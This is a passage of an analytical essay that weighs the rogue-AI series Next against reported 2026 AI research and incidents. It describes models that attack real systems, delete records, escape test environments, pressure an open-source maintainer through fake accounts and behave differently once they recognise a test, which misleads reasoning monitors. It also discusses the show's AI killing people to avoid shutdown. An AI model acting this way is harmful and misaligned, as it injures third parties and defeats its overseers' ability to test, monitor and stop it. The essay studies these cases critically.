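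Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. If the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed, their condition for progress to keep accelerating by itself is a + bc > 1. Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when existing algorithms are 1 per cent better, b is the change in that rate when the AI is 1 per cent more capable, and c is the percentage increase in the AI's capability when its algorithms improve by 1 per cent. The first term is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product bc is what LeBlanc describes, in which a better AI finds better algorithms, which make a better AI. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth fizzles out.

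They roughly estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if one extra point on a standard index of AI ability raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but they think it has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach 15 per cent soon.

AI systems were doing AI research by 2026. In November, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Research acceleration* (2026), on how much its coding agents were speeding up its own work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching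 training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. All these figures are estimates, and OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

The company wrote in an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Unlike these agents, neXt does not need people to direct its work or intervene in it.

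The strongest evidence for LeBlanc came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It commissioned *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

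Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Computing power also drives progress, so for total progress to double, software must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally in finding those improvements, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the present speedup in labour is nearer tenfold. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, had argued in March, before these figures came out, that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff.

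METR's finding does not contradict the 9 per cent estimate. Anthropic's progress can double while the company adds staff and computers, but Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the acceleration would continue without these additions. LeBlanc assumes in his speech that it would.

The episode is least realistic in showing neXt improve itself alone and in secret. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At OpenAI and Anthropic it is a whole company, in which agents help people build a later model. By the second episode neXt is down to one machine, which should leave it very short of computing power for experiments, one of the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues list.

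One real measure has changed by nearly as much as LeBlanc's figure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. But that took seven years, and it means that the same ability took less time to train, not that any model became 700 times smarter.

### Hiding what it can do

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any advanced AI with a goal would try to protect itself unless its designers took care to prevent this. "Angel Lust" tests for that drive. The test was likely to fail because, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains, a dangerous AI looks the same as a safe one until it stops cooperating. Bostrom called that moment the treacherous turn.

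How much LeBlanc should learn from neXt's obedience depends on how easily a scheming AI would see through his bluff. Suppose he starts with even odds that neXt is scheming, and he runs the test on 100 schemers and 100 harmless AIs. The harmless AIs always obey, while the schemers obey only if they see through the bluff and so know that obeying is safe. If 90 schemers see through it, they make up 90 of the 190 AIs that obey, so the chance that neXt is scheming falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If 10 see through it, they make up 10 of the 110 that obey, and the chance falls to 9 per cent.

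Since neXt could search its own code for the subroutine, the first case is much closer to the truth. LeBlanc is right about neXt, but he learned almost nothing from the test, and the little he did learn counts against his theory.

People who test real models have a similar problem. Anthropic described one case in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. During a hacking exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. Researchers reran the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned later, it was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers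 said that no outside observer would see the answer.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation, so Anthropic was cautious about predicting what they would do in a real setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had the same difficulty when it replayed an incident of its own. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may be partly a real improvement and partly a result of the models recognising the test.

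This differs somewhat from playing dumb, because Anthropic found no sign that Claude tried to conceal evidence of its actions, and Mythos 5 plainly did not hide its abilities. But a monitoring program that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led it, too, to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An AI can evidently mislead its overseers without a plan like the one Coto gave neXt.

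### Leaving the box and attacking people

Mythos 5 reached real systems because a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open during testing. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, in which the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. The staff at Zava also wrongly believe that neXt is isolated, but its connection comes from a router that an engineer was bribed to install, and neXt knows about it. The model in Anthropic's tests had to work out for itself that what it had been told was false.

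The models then acted in quite different ways. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, the closest of these acts to neXt's attack on the FBI's files. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after it was unable to abort its task.

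Some of this behaviour fits Omohundro's prediction that AIs would acquire resources for almost any goal. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed to pay for something to complete the exercise, and neXt makes money for Akers for a similar reason. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between copies of the model. The company searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious as these four. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

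OpenAI's agents went further, if the California Attorney General's allegations are right. The November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of letting hundreds of agents escape a test environment in July. The state alleges that the agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In its September post, OpenAI confirmed that agents had compromised its own research systems and that it paused some training in response.

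The Attorney General rejects comparisons to *Next*, dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI in the complaint and blaming a company for testing models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. That description also fits Ted LeBlanc. The viewer who listed the pilot's ideas noticed that Zava's goals were not aligned with everyone else's.

neXt differs most from these systems in going after individuals. Coto told Assignment X that if people try to stop neXt from carrying out its programming, "those individuals need to be stopped". The closest parallel is the incident that the UK AI Security Institute replayed. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute reported no harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this from the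 other incidents because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The maintainer, like Weiss, was a stranger in the way. But Mythos 5 wanted its code accepted, and neXt wants to survive.

### Befriending a child

Bostrom counted social manipulation among the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous. neXt uses it on Ethan, an eight-year-old, which doesn't require superintelligence. By 2026, many children could have had a similar conversation with a commercial chatbot.

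Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

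These are allegations about an unsafe product, whereas neXt has a plan. It gives Ethan the code to the gun safe because his mother is investigating it. If the states are right, the scene at Ethan's desk could go badly wrong with a chatbot that has no plan and just keeps agreeing with an unhappy child. Coto was right to place the danger in a private conversation that parents only half hear, but he gave it a more sinister cause than the real cases seem to need.

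### Where neXt breaks Coto's rules

Coto told Assignment X that an AI in hiding would go after people "in the smallest way possible, so as not to be detected". Ramming Weiss's car hardly fits that description, particularly when his glucose monitor is already malfunctioning and a quieter death looks possible. The crash brings in the FBI, and his life support then fails, making two fatal-looking accidents in quick succession.

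neXt was short of time, though. Weiss had photographed its code and was driving to the home of the man most likely to recognise it. CM later finds no trace of hacking, so the crash might well have passed for a driver's mistake. What undoes neXt is the videotape with LeBlanc's address on it, which it had no way of reading through a network. On what neXt could know, killing Weiss was a reasonable gamble, and even an AI a thousand times smarter than people can lose one of those.

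Erasing the FBI's evidence is harder to defend, because Ted is still waiting to consult his board about shutting neXt down. But Akers has confessed by then, so neXt has little left to hide from the people in the server room, and it may be erasing the evidence only to keep Salazar busy while it gets away.

neXt wins over Akers with gambling tips but offers nothing to LeBlanc, who is dying. A subtler AI might have tried to win over LeBlanc instead by offering him a cure, since Coto told Assignment X that a superintelligence could probably find cures for almost all diseases very quickly. The best defence of neXt's choice is that a cure would expose neXt, because no harmless digital assistant could produce one.

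The Zava engineer's talk of opinions and feelings is also hard to reconcile with Coto's insistence that neXt was not self-aware. It led Signal Horizon's reviewer to wonder why neXt was "so angry" and to explain self-improvement as something a system does once it becomes self-aware. Good's argument doesn't require self-awareness, only that a machine be good at designing machines.

Salesmanship aside, the engineer could be using the words loosely. In Bell's recap, the engineer credits neXt's "cognitive architecture", and a program might well have internal states that act as opinions by steering what it says and does, without experiencing anything. Real developers use similar language. In July 2026, Anthropic explained the attacks by what Claude believed about its surroundings. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what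 Claude said.
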